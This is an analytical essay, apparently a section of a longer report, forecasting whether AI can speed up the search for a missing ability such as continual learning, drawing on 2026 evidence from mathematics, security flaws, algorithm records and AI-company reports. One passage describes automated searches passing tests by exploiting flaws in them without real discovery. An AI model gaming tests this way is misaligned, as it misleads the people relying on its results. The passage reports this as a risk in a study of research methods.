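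Developers could also make up for the missing ability. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write useful notes by rewarding them for how well they do on later tasks with those notes. The method would penalise long notes to keep them short enough for a model to consult at once. The author had not tested the proposal.

Other methods do change the weights. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher is given a task and an expert's demonstration, while the student is given only the task. Training makes the student's answers more like the teacher's, so the model needs the demonstration less. The new skill still comes from the expert, so this doesn't contradict Byrnes's prediction that language models can't, without outside help, invent useful new concepts and train themselves to use them.

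As Kokotajlo suggests, pooling the experience of many copies could make up for slow learning. Suppose a person learns to judge a certain kind of experiment after ten attempts, while an AI needs a thousand. If a thousand copies each make one attempt, the developer can train the next model on all the results. A commenter on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* suggests treating a series of models as the learner, with one large step of learning at each release. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes billions of human-like intelligences that can merge everything they learn, but he sees this as a feature of actual AGI, which he expects in the next decade or two.

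Pooling is promising for coding because examples are plentiful. It doesn't work for experiments so expensive that the whole industry runs only a few a year, because they yield too little experience to pool.

### Whether a small test is enough

How much AI helps depends largely on how much work it takes to check a candidate. If people test n candidates a year and each has a small chance q of being the missing idea, the hazard rate is about n × q. AI can easily raise n by proposing more candidates, but raising q takes good judgement.

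Suppose people propose 1,000 candidates a year, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right. The hazard rate is then 5% a year. If AI adds 100,000 candidates a year, each only a hundredth as likely to be right, they add another 5 percentage points. AI then doubles the hazard rate even though its judgement is a hundred times worse than people's.

If each test takes one H100 chip an hour, about a dozen chips can test all 101,000 candidates in a year. But if each test takes 1,000 chips for a month, testing the 1,000 human candidates alone in a year would take about 83,000 chips. A developer who can't afford that can test only a handful of candidates, so AI's long list is useless unless AI can also help choose which ones to test.

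Small tests are sometimes wrong, but developers can use them as a series of filters. Suppose 1% of the bad candidates pass each test, and each test takes a hundred times as much computing as the one before. Of the 100,000 AI candidates, about 1,000 go on to a test of 100 chip-hours and about 10 to a test of 10,000 chip-hours. Each round takes about 100,000 chip-hours in total, so about 34 chips can do all three rounds in a year.

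These filters fail if the right idea does badly in small tests. If it has only a one in ten chance of passing the first test, AI's contribution drops from 5% a year to 0.5%. The filters can also let through tricks that exploit a flaw in the test. Benson-Tilsen gives an example for his own criterion of using 300 times less data. Somebody could train a small model on the internal activity of a large one and claim to have used very little data, without having discovered anything about how to learn from less. An automated search might find many such tricks, and they would also pass any later tests that had the same flaw.

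How easy the idea is to test depends on which ability is missing.

| Missing ability | What a test would take |
|---|---|
| Learning language from as few words as a child hears | Minutes to hours on one chip, with an automatic score |
| Learning a job over several weeks | A model good enough to start the job, and probably weeks of observation |
| A brain-like learning algorithm, as Byrnes describes it | Little computing, but perhaps few signs of success until it is nearly complete |
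| Forming good new concepts, as Benson-Tilsen describes it | Experts who can judge whether the concepts are good |

People disagree about how much it would cost to train a brain-like algorithm. Byrnes thinks such an algorithm could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. A thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22, which ten H100s could do in about three weeks at their rated speed. In 2025, a participant in the discussion of his essay estimated that 3 × 10^23 operations, roughly what a human brain does in a lifetime, would cost about $200,000. At that price, one of Byrnes's training runs would cost about $13,000, and $100 million would pay for 7,500 of them.

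A reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, apparently by Ryan Greenblatt, predicts that the first useful versions will be far less efficient and might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. At the same price for compute, one training run would cost $200 million, so a budget of $100 million a year would pay for one every two years.

Automated search would not be easy under either view. If Byrnes is right, AI agents could run thousands of trials, but most would look like failures until somebody had nearly all of the algorithm, so an automatic score would have little to reward. If the reply is right, early versions would show useful partial results, but only to companies that could afford enormous training runs. AI would help most if trials needed little computing power and showed partial progress.

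The circularity objection is strongest if the idea's value appears only at large scale. Developers can then run only a few trials a year, so most of the work is choosing which to fund. This takes research taste, which an AI may be unable to learn from so few examples. One solution is to measure how a method's advantage changes across several small model sizes, which would have revealed the transformer's promise. This would not detect an idea that has no advantage at all in small models, so somebody would have to fund a large trial without that evidence.

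### Can the new method build on the old one?

The objection also assumes that AI lacks the ability completely until somebody finds the idea. But there may be weak or partial versions of the new method between the old methods and the full version. The long reply to *Foom & Doom 1* expects weaker versions to come first, and suggests that developers might combine them with language models. AI would then gain some of the missing ability during the search, and could use it to help with the rest of the search.

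Suppose the search takes 13.5 years at today's pace and has four equal parts. If AI can't help until all four are complete, it takes the full 13.5 years. If the pace rises to two, three and then four times today's as researchers complete the first three parts, it takes 7 years. If the first two parts make no difference and completing the third raises the pace to four times today's, it takes 11 years.

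Byrnes's view is closest to the last case, or to no help at all. He doubts that researchers can usefully add parts of the brain's algorithm to a language model. He thinks the cortex is the crucial part, and that developers already know about the others, such as learning from reward, and use them where they help. He also expects that adding imitation, the source of most of a language model's abilities, would hold a brain-like system back. When people hear something they don't understand, they usually ask what it means, whereas a language model learns to repeat it. The reply argues that people do learn from imitation, and that developers need only find some use for the vast amount of human text. Neither view has experimental support.

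Some people inside AI companies have been more optimistic about continual learning than Patel and Sutskever, who saw it as a major obstacle. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, on the news site Transformer, Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026. If the problem is as easy as Douglas expects, solving it may not take much of a search, and whether AI can help would matter little.

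The participant who estimated the price of a lifetime's worth of computation also asked how likely AGI would be without counting on language models. He expected that price to fall from $200,000 to about $30,000 within five years, which would let many more people run experiments at that scale. But he thought such reasons alone shouldn't lead anyone to put the chance of AGI in the next ten years above about 25%. His own estimate would be around 20% if progress in present methods stalled. He thought language models raised the chance substantially, partly because a new method could build on them.

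How much AI help raises the 20% ten-year chance depends heavily on the circularity objection. The 20% corresponds to a hazard rate of about 2.2% a year and a median wait of 31 years. If it leaves out AI help, and AI makes the search three times as fast, the ten-year chance rises to 49%. If 80% of the search is invention that AI can't help with, as in the third row of the first table, the chance rises only to 24%.

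### Whether AI draws effort to familiar directions

AI could even slow the search by making familiar work more attractive. According to Byrnes, some people doing very original work report that language models get confused and fall back on concepts from their training data. A researcher who relies on such a model may find that her unusual design gradually becomes a standard one. These are anecdotes from early 2026, and better models may do this less.

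AI could also have this effect when its suggestions are good, because it helps more with standard methods. Suppose 10% of researchers work on alternatives to standard methods, and AI makes them 1.5 times as productive but makes everyone else three times as productive. If half of the researchers on alternatives switch to standard methods as a result, the remaining 5% accomplish three-quarters as much as the original 10% did without AI. A search with a median of 13.5 years would then have a median of 18.

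Some evidence suggests that researchers favor familiar methods. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text a model can consult while it works. That approach leaves current models unchanged and sets aside the question of how to update their weights. This observation doesn't show that AI tools caused the preference, since researchers have good reasons of their own to start with the models they have.

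Automation could instead push people toward alternatives to present methods. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes guesses that scaling and the search for better algorithms compete for effort, so limits on scaling would speed up the search. If AI took over most of the routine work on present methods, the people who now do that work might likewise turn to alternatives. If the share of people working on alternatives rose from 10% to 30%, and AI still made them 1.5 times as productive, that work would go 4.5 times as fast as before, and the 13.5-year median would fall to 3 years.

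## What AI has measurably added to discovery

By late 2026, AI had contributed to enough discoveries for forecasters to check some of these arguments against results. In most cases, somebody had stated the target beforehand and could check the answer, so the AI only had to reach it. In a few, the AI also had to decide what was worth trying and when the evidence was good enough. Success with stated targets is encouraging if a program could score the missing ability, such as learning language from few words, but it is weaker evidence about a search for a learning algorithm that nobody can yet describe.

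### Software vulnerabilities

Finding security flaws in software is close to an ideal task for AI because the target is clear, a working attack proves that a flaw is real, and large programs contain many flaws. If AI's effect on discovery became visible around January 2026, it should be easiest to see here, and reports of new flaws did rise sharply. The fourth column of the table scales each 2026 count to a full year and compares it with 2025.

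| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | 2026 reports with a sign of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 18, and probably 9 more |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 26 |

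AI agents collected these counts and the other public records of discovery below, and the people who audited this data expect that some mistakes remain. It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Without the 27 reports linked to AI, OpenSSL's yearly pace would still be more than three times that of 2025. People may have used AI without saying so, or may just have searched harder.

Many of the new finds are minor. At cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. The number that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10%, but attacks often come months after a flaw is reported. The number of serious finds has also risen. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 flaws of high or critical severity from notable organisations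 in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April.

Part of the rise comes from spending. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws, so the counts reflect a much larger search, not how much AI adds to each hour of work. A missing idea also differs from a security flaw in that there may be only one to find.

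### Mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are a better comparison. The problem is still stated in advance and a proof can settle it, but solving it may require a new idea.

The amount of mathematics has certainly grown. Researchers posted 377 new papers on combinatorics to the main preprint server in January 2026 and 743 in July, while the monthly average for 2025 was 368. The number of papers says little about their value, so lists of problems that mathematicians drew up before AI could help are more informative. By August, AI had helped to settle three problems from five such lists:

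- the Jacobian conjecture, about when one polynomial map can undo another, to which Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample in three and more dimensions
- a problem from Ben Green's list of 100, which Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro answered in the negative
- half of another problem on Green's list, for which OpenAI's Astra constructed a group (an algebraic structure) of a kind that nobody had known to exist

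The three results on Green's problems in the first eight months of 2026 are weak evidence of a faster pace. They include the half problem and one result for which nobody has credited AI. Mathematicians solved 13 of the problems between 2019 and 2025, a little under two a year. At that rate, three or more results in eight months would happen by chance about 13% of the time. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry has had 17 solutions, none attributed to AI.

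Paul Erdős left a much larger collection of problems. The number solved rose in 2026, when many solutions were attributed to AI, but it had also risen in 2024, and nobody has explained why. The solution dates are also unreliable. The pace would be easier to judge with a benchmark that fixes its problems in advance. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a larger collection of unsolved research problems for this purpose.

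For forecasting when a missing idea will be found, the content of these results matters more than their number. They show that AI can contribute to answers that specialists had looked for without success, which takes more than assembling known facts. But a counterexample can be very hard to find and easy to check, and finding one does not necessarily require a new concept. Benson-Tilsen's test was whether AI can invent concepts that mathematicians find interesting, so a solved problem passes only if the solution contains such a concept.

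AI can also make more of the choices within a stated problem than it once could. Anthropic says that a result related to the Riemann hypothesis came from a staff member who was not a mathematician asking Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and leaving the mathematical choices to the model. In this self-reported account, Claude chose how to work on a problem that a person had given it.

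### Algorithms with a public record

Seven fields have public records of progress in improving algorithms, and none shows a clear change of pace from AI. Since improvements to algorithms are also easy to check, this suggests that easy checking alone is not enough for AI to speed up discovery.

| Record | Measure of progress | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a set error | Regular since September 2025 | Five contributions |
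| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | Latest accepted record cut the time by 23% | The latest record |
| Stockfish | Chess strength on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One speed improvement of 0.6% |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program | 13.1% in 2024, 0.6% in 2025 | None |
| MIPLIB | Best solutions to standard optimisation problems | Active, but not rising | None stated |
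| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed Wikipedia file | None since October 2023 | None |
| Matrix multiplication | Proved limit on the operations needed for very large matrices | Tiny improvements, the latest in 2024 | None |

The nanoGPT contest is the closest of these to AI research. Contestants change a language model's training code and measure how long the model takes to reach a given error on the same hardware. Since 2019, training has become about 700 times faster, and the five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that speedup. Jerry Tworek, an AI researcher, remarked that so many tokens had gone into the contest with so little result.

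The slow progress is puzzling because AI does well on similar tasks elsewhere. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported new records on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. According to Gaugr, a software vendor, Anthropic reports that Claude went from making benchmark code 3 times faster to 52 times faster in under a year. A benchmark program may have plenty of obvious waste left in it, whereas people have been improving Stockfish for more than a decade. If that explains the difference, AI is good at finding improvements that nobody has looked for, but less good where many people have already looked. A missing AI idea could be in either kind of area.

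Having seven records makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The latest Gurobi release is from 2025 and the latest matrix result is from 2024, so neither could show a change that began in 2026. A moderate change in chess would also be hard to see. By the earlier estimate for Stockfish, tripling the testing effort would speed up progress by about half, adding only about 15 rating points by August.

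The records also don't cover work that companies keep private. Laboratories have good reason to hide improvements in training, and they may be finding many more than before. Anthropic limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with requests to develop frontier language models, so contestants outside the company can't use it freely on such work. If nanoGPT shows no clear acceleration, that is evidence about AI as the public can use it, but it doesn't rule out a large acceleration inside the companies.

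### Figures from inside the companies

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic says AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is the fourth level of the Epoch AI scale that Anthropic uses to measure its own automation. At the third level, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic based its count on internal records such as Slack messages.

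At the fifth level, AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic found no work at that level. The rise to 26% therefore shows that AI completes more of each task it receives, while people still choose most of what to work on. The 26% is also a share of work, not a measure of how much faster research goes. If Claude did that share instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

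OpenAI's account is similar and also self-reported. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company says it has built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Yet more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

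That last figure could mislead, because deciding to drop a project takes far fewer words than writing a program. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Inventing a new kind of learning could be one of those tasks.

Outside reviewers have checked some of Anthropic's claims. In November, METR assessed the company and put progress at about twice its earlier pace, which is the best evidence that AI speeds up research as a whole. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate from Anthropic's own index of test scores as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate varies more with the method than that interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026)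 reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree about it. Evidence from public models is also inconclusive. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at these models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. METR's tests of public models point to fast progress, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

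Anthropic has been more cautious about whether its pace has doubled. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In a stock-market filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which implies that it didn't think it had done so yet. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it had. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

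Staff give much larger figures for their own work. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

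Both kinds of figure could be right. If AI makes 45% of the work go 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole goes 1.7 times as fast, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic. We can't tell from the published figures whether the other 55% includes the choice of research directions or is time spent waiting for experiments.

METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR saw data on unreleased models and interviewed researchers, so its conclusion is better evidence than the public record. It suggests that AI had not independently found a major new training method at Anthropic by October 2026. It doesn't show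 how much AI had helped people to find one.

### Research questions without a score

These measures come mostly from work with clear instructions or checkable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents do when nobody supplies a score. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model.

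For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. It had to choose its own hypotheses and experiments and write a paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded its work as they would a submission to the conference.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The engineering went far better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed help with only one software bug. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

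The agents had enough ideas, and the original authors noted that the agents' hypotheses resembled the ones people had started with. The agents failed because they gave up on these hypotheses too soon. They tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated negative results as final. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Since the agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, quick rejections left them with the weakest approach. When other AI systems reviewed the research and criticised it, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

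This habit would be especially harmful in a search for a missing idea. An agent that judged the transformer by one badly designed small experiment might have dropped it. More copies of such an agent would propose more ideas, but would also wrongly reject more of them. A researcher can keep control of these decisions and still leave the engineering to agents, which is roughly how OpenAI describes its own practice.

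Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. Newer models could do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

The experiment also suggests how developers might fix this weakness. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in reinforcement learning to train agents to produce it. But both papers in the experiment were poor, so it doesn't show whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

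Even in this experiment, people chose the research question. Other projects have had AI generate whole papers and send them to conferences for blind review. In 2025, one of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. The same year, the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at a main conference, with people helping to prepare and defend it.

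Peer-review acceptance of AI-generated papers is weak evidence that AI can choose good problems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers with little effort and report only the acceptances.

### New architectures and learning methods

The most direct evidence that AI can help find a missing idea would be a smaller discovery of the same kind, in which an AI found a new architecture or learning method that then worked in a large model. The public examples fall short of this in different ways.

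In two results reported by AI companies, AI made models more efficient to train or run but did not change how they learn. Google DeepMind says its AlphaEvolve, an automated search for better programs, made an important part of Gemini's code 23% faster and reduced the model's training time by 1%. That improvement worked in a full-sized system, but it was a faster way to do the same mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made OpenAI's models generate text over 15% more efficiently.

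Other projects are closer in subject matter but still small. The survey by Kirgis and colleagues describes one system that repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer, and another that improves a method for training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The second system's developers report that it did better than people in a limited comparison. In both cases, people chose the goal and a program scored the results.

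A company could have found such a method with AI and kept it secret. Anthropic redacted the evidence that would help others speed up, and McCandlish defends the redaction by saying that this evidence might give them a "roadmap". Given METR's conclusion, a discovery by AI alone is unlikely at Anthropic, but METR didn't assess any other company.

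## Delays before the search begins and after the idea is found

AI can't speed up a search that nobody has started, and developers still have to build a working system after a discovery. In the Astral Codex Ten essay where he estimates the wait for a new paradigm from past ones, Alexander expects both delays to be short. He argues that as long as bigger language models keep improving, leading AI companies don't need another method and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress continues from where it stopped.

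### Has the search already begun?

People who left the leading companies describe them much as Alexander does. In Patel's November 2025 interview, Sutskever calls scaling a very low-risk way to invest, because a company that buys more data and computing power knows it will get a better model, while one that pays researchers to look for something new may get nothing. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, says he left because fundamental research was no longer a priority there, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*.

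But both men then founded laboratories to look for new methods, and investors are funding many others. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 such "neolabs" that started within two years and raised $23 billion. Etzioni, in *The Virgin Unicorns*, counts about $30 billion for twelve companies in May 2026, more than half of it for Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus. He writes that all twelve argue, in some form, that scaling language models won't reach AGI. Not all of the money is necessarily for finding a missing idea, since some of the companies work on new chips or on automating science.

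Four laboratories have aims closer to a missing idea.

| Laboratory | Aim | Raised by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Sutskever) | A research direction it keeps secret | About $8 billion |
| Flapping Airplanes | Training on far less data | About $1.2 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Learning from experience instead of human data | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | Models of how the world works, instead of language models | About $1 billion |

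Most of these figures come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on *AI 2027*. The four companies have raised about $11 billion in total. Patel mentions public estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments, so that total would pay for about two years of experiments at one leading company.

Flapping Airplanes is considering replacing gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights of nearly every neural network during training. That would be a radical change, but some of the company's work is ordinary engineering. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* that it has also been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips.

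Alexander therefore seems roughly right about the leading companies, but new laboratories have begun the search without them. Even a small search can shorten the wait if little work was done before. For example, if work on alternatives stayed flat from 2012 to 2026, and each doubling of cumulative effort has a 50% chance of finding the idea, the median wait is 14 years. If the new laboratories make the work five times as large, the wait falls to 2.8 years. The true increase is probably smaller than the funding suggests, because some of these researchers would have done similar work at universities. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that the laboratories are drawing promising students away from academia.

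### If no existing proposal works

Sutskever describes how companies moved from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning, a method researchers had known for decades. This supports Alexander's view that companies can turn to something they already have. But by Patel's earlier count, getting from GPT-4 to the first reasoning model took two years, even with a method that worked.

The next step depends on whether any existing proposal contains the missing idea. Suppose each of the 29 neolabs has one proposal with an independent 5% chance of being right. The chance that none of them is right is 23%, rising to 75% if each proposal has only a 1% chance. But the proposals are probably not independent, since most of the founders trained at the same few companies and universities. If they share a wrong assumption, all their proposals could fail.

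The table shows how this affects the wait after a stall. If an existing proposal works, companies find out within months. Otherwise, the search continues with the 5% yearly chance of success from the opening examples.

| Chance that an existing proposal works | Median wait after the stall | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.5 years | 45 years |
| 25% | 8 years | 39 years |
| 50% | A few months | 31 years |
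| 75% | A few months | 18 years |

Alexander's "few months" is a reasonable median for someone who thinks an existing proposal has at least an even chance of working. Even then, a wait of decades is still quite possible. Byrnes points out that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out the brain's learning algorithm, without success.

There may also be no clear stall. Language models could keep getting better at coding and mathematics, and keep bringing in revenue, while remaining unable to learn on the job. Leading companies would then have little reason to change their approach, and the search would continue mainly in smaller laboratories.

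### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Five years passed between the transformer paper in 2017 and ChatGPT in late 2022. Alexander says most of that time went into scaling up. According to Sutskever, none of the original experiments used more than 64 graphics processors from 2017, which he thinks equal about two of today's. OpenAI then built larger and larger language models on the design, releasing GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. As Patel notes in the interview, the transformer did not become famous immediately. People adopted it as it proved effective with more and more computing power.

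Scaling explains the first three years better than the last two. GPT-3 was already a very large model, but ChatGPT came more than two years later. During that time OpenAI developed ways to train language models on people's ratings, which Alexander himself lists as a separate landmark. Having all the computing power in 2017 might have saved about three of the five years, but researchers would still have had to develop the later ideas.

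ChatGPT was also not AGI, so getting from an idea to AGI could take longer. In an online debate, Byrnes used the same history to argue that development can be fast. In 2018 there were one or two papers on language models of this kind, and by 2025 the models could solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. He suggested starting from even odds that a new paradigm would go from obscure papers to AGI within seven years. His opponent replied that language models had not become AGI in seven years, and that even the forecasts of people who expect them to do so soon imply a total of 9 to 14 years.

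### Computing power waiting for a new method

Alexander expects the next delay to be shorter because companies have already built the data centres. He writes that if somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

The growth in training computation supports his view. Training GPT-4 took about 500,000 times as much computation as all the experiments in the transformer paper, and developers needed years to raise the money and install the chips for that increase. Today 10,000 H100s could do GPT-4's training computation in about three weeks at their rated speed, and leading companies own far more chips than that.

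One new direction has received a large amount of computing power before producing anything for sale. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that it was investing in Safe Superintelligence and that the startup's computing power would increase tenfold. Sutskever said the company had research "worthy of scaling up" after two years of work. NVIDIA had seen some of that research, but it also sells the chips, and outsiders cannot check the results.

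FutureSearch doesn't expect the extra computing power to bring quick success. Its median date for Safe Superintelligence's first frontier model is April 2031, almost five years after the announcement, with a range from November 2027 to July 2039. For AMI Labs, the median is June 2039. These dates account for the possibility that the research fails, so they overstate how long it takes to build a system from an idea that works. FutureSearch acknowledges that success at AMI Labs would barely show up on its measures. If a small laboratory published a successful method, a company with more chips could develop it sooner.

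More chips don't remove every delay. Companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. They have also optimised their software for transformers, so a very different method might run slowly at first. If a system has to learn a job over two months, three successive rounds of trials take six months, however many chips are available.

### Is there a short path to superintelligence?

Byrnes makes a stronger claim in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects superintelligence within two years of a brain-like method first producing results that look impressive and relevant to AGI. He defines superintelligence as AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses that getting from those first results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, compared with millions in *AI 2027*.

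Byrnes's argument depends on how the two kinds of AI gain abilities. Language models imitate human text, which makes them useful early but helps them little in going beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing. Byrnes thinks any problem that kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from using language well or doing intellectual work that language models can't, so developers would have solved nearly all the problems by the time it looked impressive. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes very little more.

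He also expects each training run to be short, because he thinks a brain-like system needs so little computing power that developers could take it from a random start to adult human level in a couple of weeks. In a note from July 2026, he says that to the extent language models have needed a long series of efficiency improvements, it is because they depend on data and computing power in a way that a brain-like system wouldn't.

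Even if Byrnes is right, the total wait may still be long. On his account, most of the work comes before the first impressive results, when few people notice it. A forecaster who uses Byrnes's two years for the last part of the wait should therefore count those earlier years as part of the search.

The critic who expects weaker versions first gives the main reply, that a simple idea can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing one took many years of research. Another participant imagined that the brain's algorithm might consist of 20 separate innovations. The first few might produce something useful but very expensive, or something no more capable than an unskilled worker, and the rest could each be hard to find.

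Both sides can point to Go. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best in roughly 25 hours. But Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range, and early ones relied partly on imitating people. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so neither fact is much evidence about a system that has to learn every kind of work.

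The critic's own example suggests a long period of refinement. If the first versions need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, developers would need more than six years to reach the brain's efficiency if efficiency triples each year, or three years if it grows tenfold each year. However, even an expensive system is already AGI if it matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task, so most of the refinement would come after AGI and would delay only cheaper or more capable systems. The reply implies a long delay before AGI only if the early versions are also much less capable than people.

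### If growth slows around 2030

If training compute grows more slowly after this decade, as Patel expects, companies will have more reason to look for other methods. Investors are already putting money into this area because they expect a slowdown. Stanciuc reports that Asher Spector, a founder of Flapping Airplanes, told Bloomberg that the company's basic thesis is that demand for AI will outgrow the supply of chips and data.

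A slowdown could instead delay the search if disappointed investors stopped funding AI research altogether. Laboratories that already have money would be partly protected. Etzioni notes that they receive it in one large round, whereas biotech companies usually receive money in stages as they reach scientific goals. A large round lets a laboratory keep going through a few bad years, but it doesn't help anyone who has a new idea after the funding stops.

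Once the idea is found, its effect depends on how much computing power the new method needs. The table shows how long companies would take to reach the required scale if efficiency didn't improve.

| Compute needed, compared with the largest run at the time | Compute grows fourfold a year | Compute grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No more | No wait | No wait |
| 10 times as much | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
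| 1,000 times as much | 5 years | 17 years |

A method like the one Byrnes describes would be in the first row, and the critic's version might be too. Estimates of the computation in a human lifetime vary widely, but even at 3 × 10^24 operations, ten times the figure given earlier, a thousand lifetimes come to 3 × 10^27 operations. The largest training runs would reach that around the end of 2026 if they have grown fourfold a year since GPT-4. If the idea instead resembles the transformer and needs ever larger scale to show its full value, slower growth could add many years.

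### Fixed delays in a shorter search

Suppose AI cuts the search from nine years to three, but funding the search or building the system still takes another two years. The total wait falls from eleven years to five, so the whole process is only 2.2 times as fast, even though the search is three times as fast. The two-year delay rises from 18% of the total wait to 40%, and the wait can't fall below two years however fast the search becomes.

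If AI keeps improving, starting the search late delays the discovery by less than the length of the wait. For example, a search might need 13.5 years at today's pace, with the pace of research doubling every three years whether or not anyone is working on this idea. If it starts now, it ends 6.1 years from now. If it starts four years from now, it ends 7.5 years from now, only 1.4 years later, because it misses the years when research is slowest. Four years of building after the discovery would add the full four years unless AI sped up the building as well.

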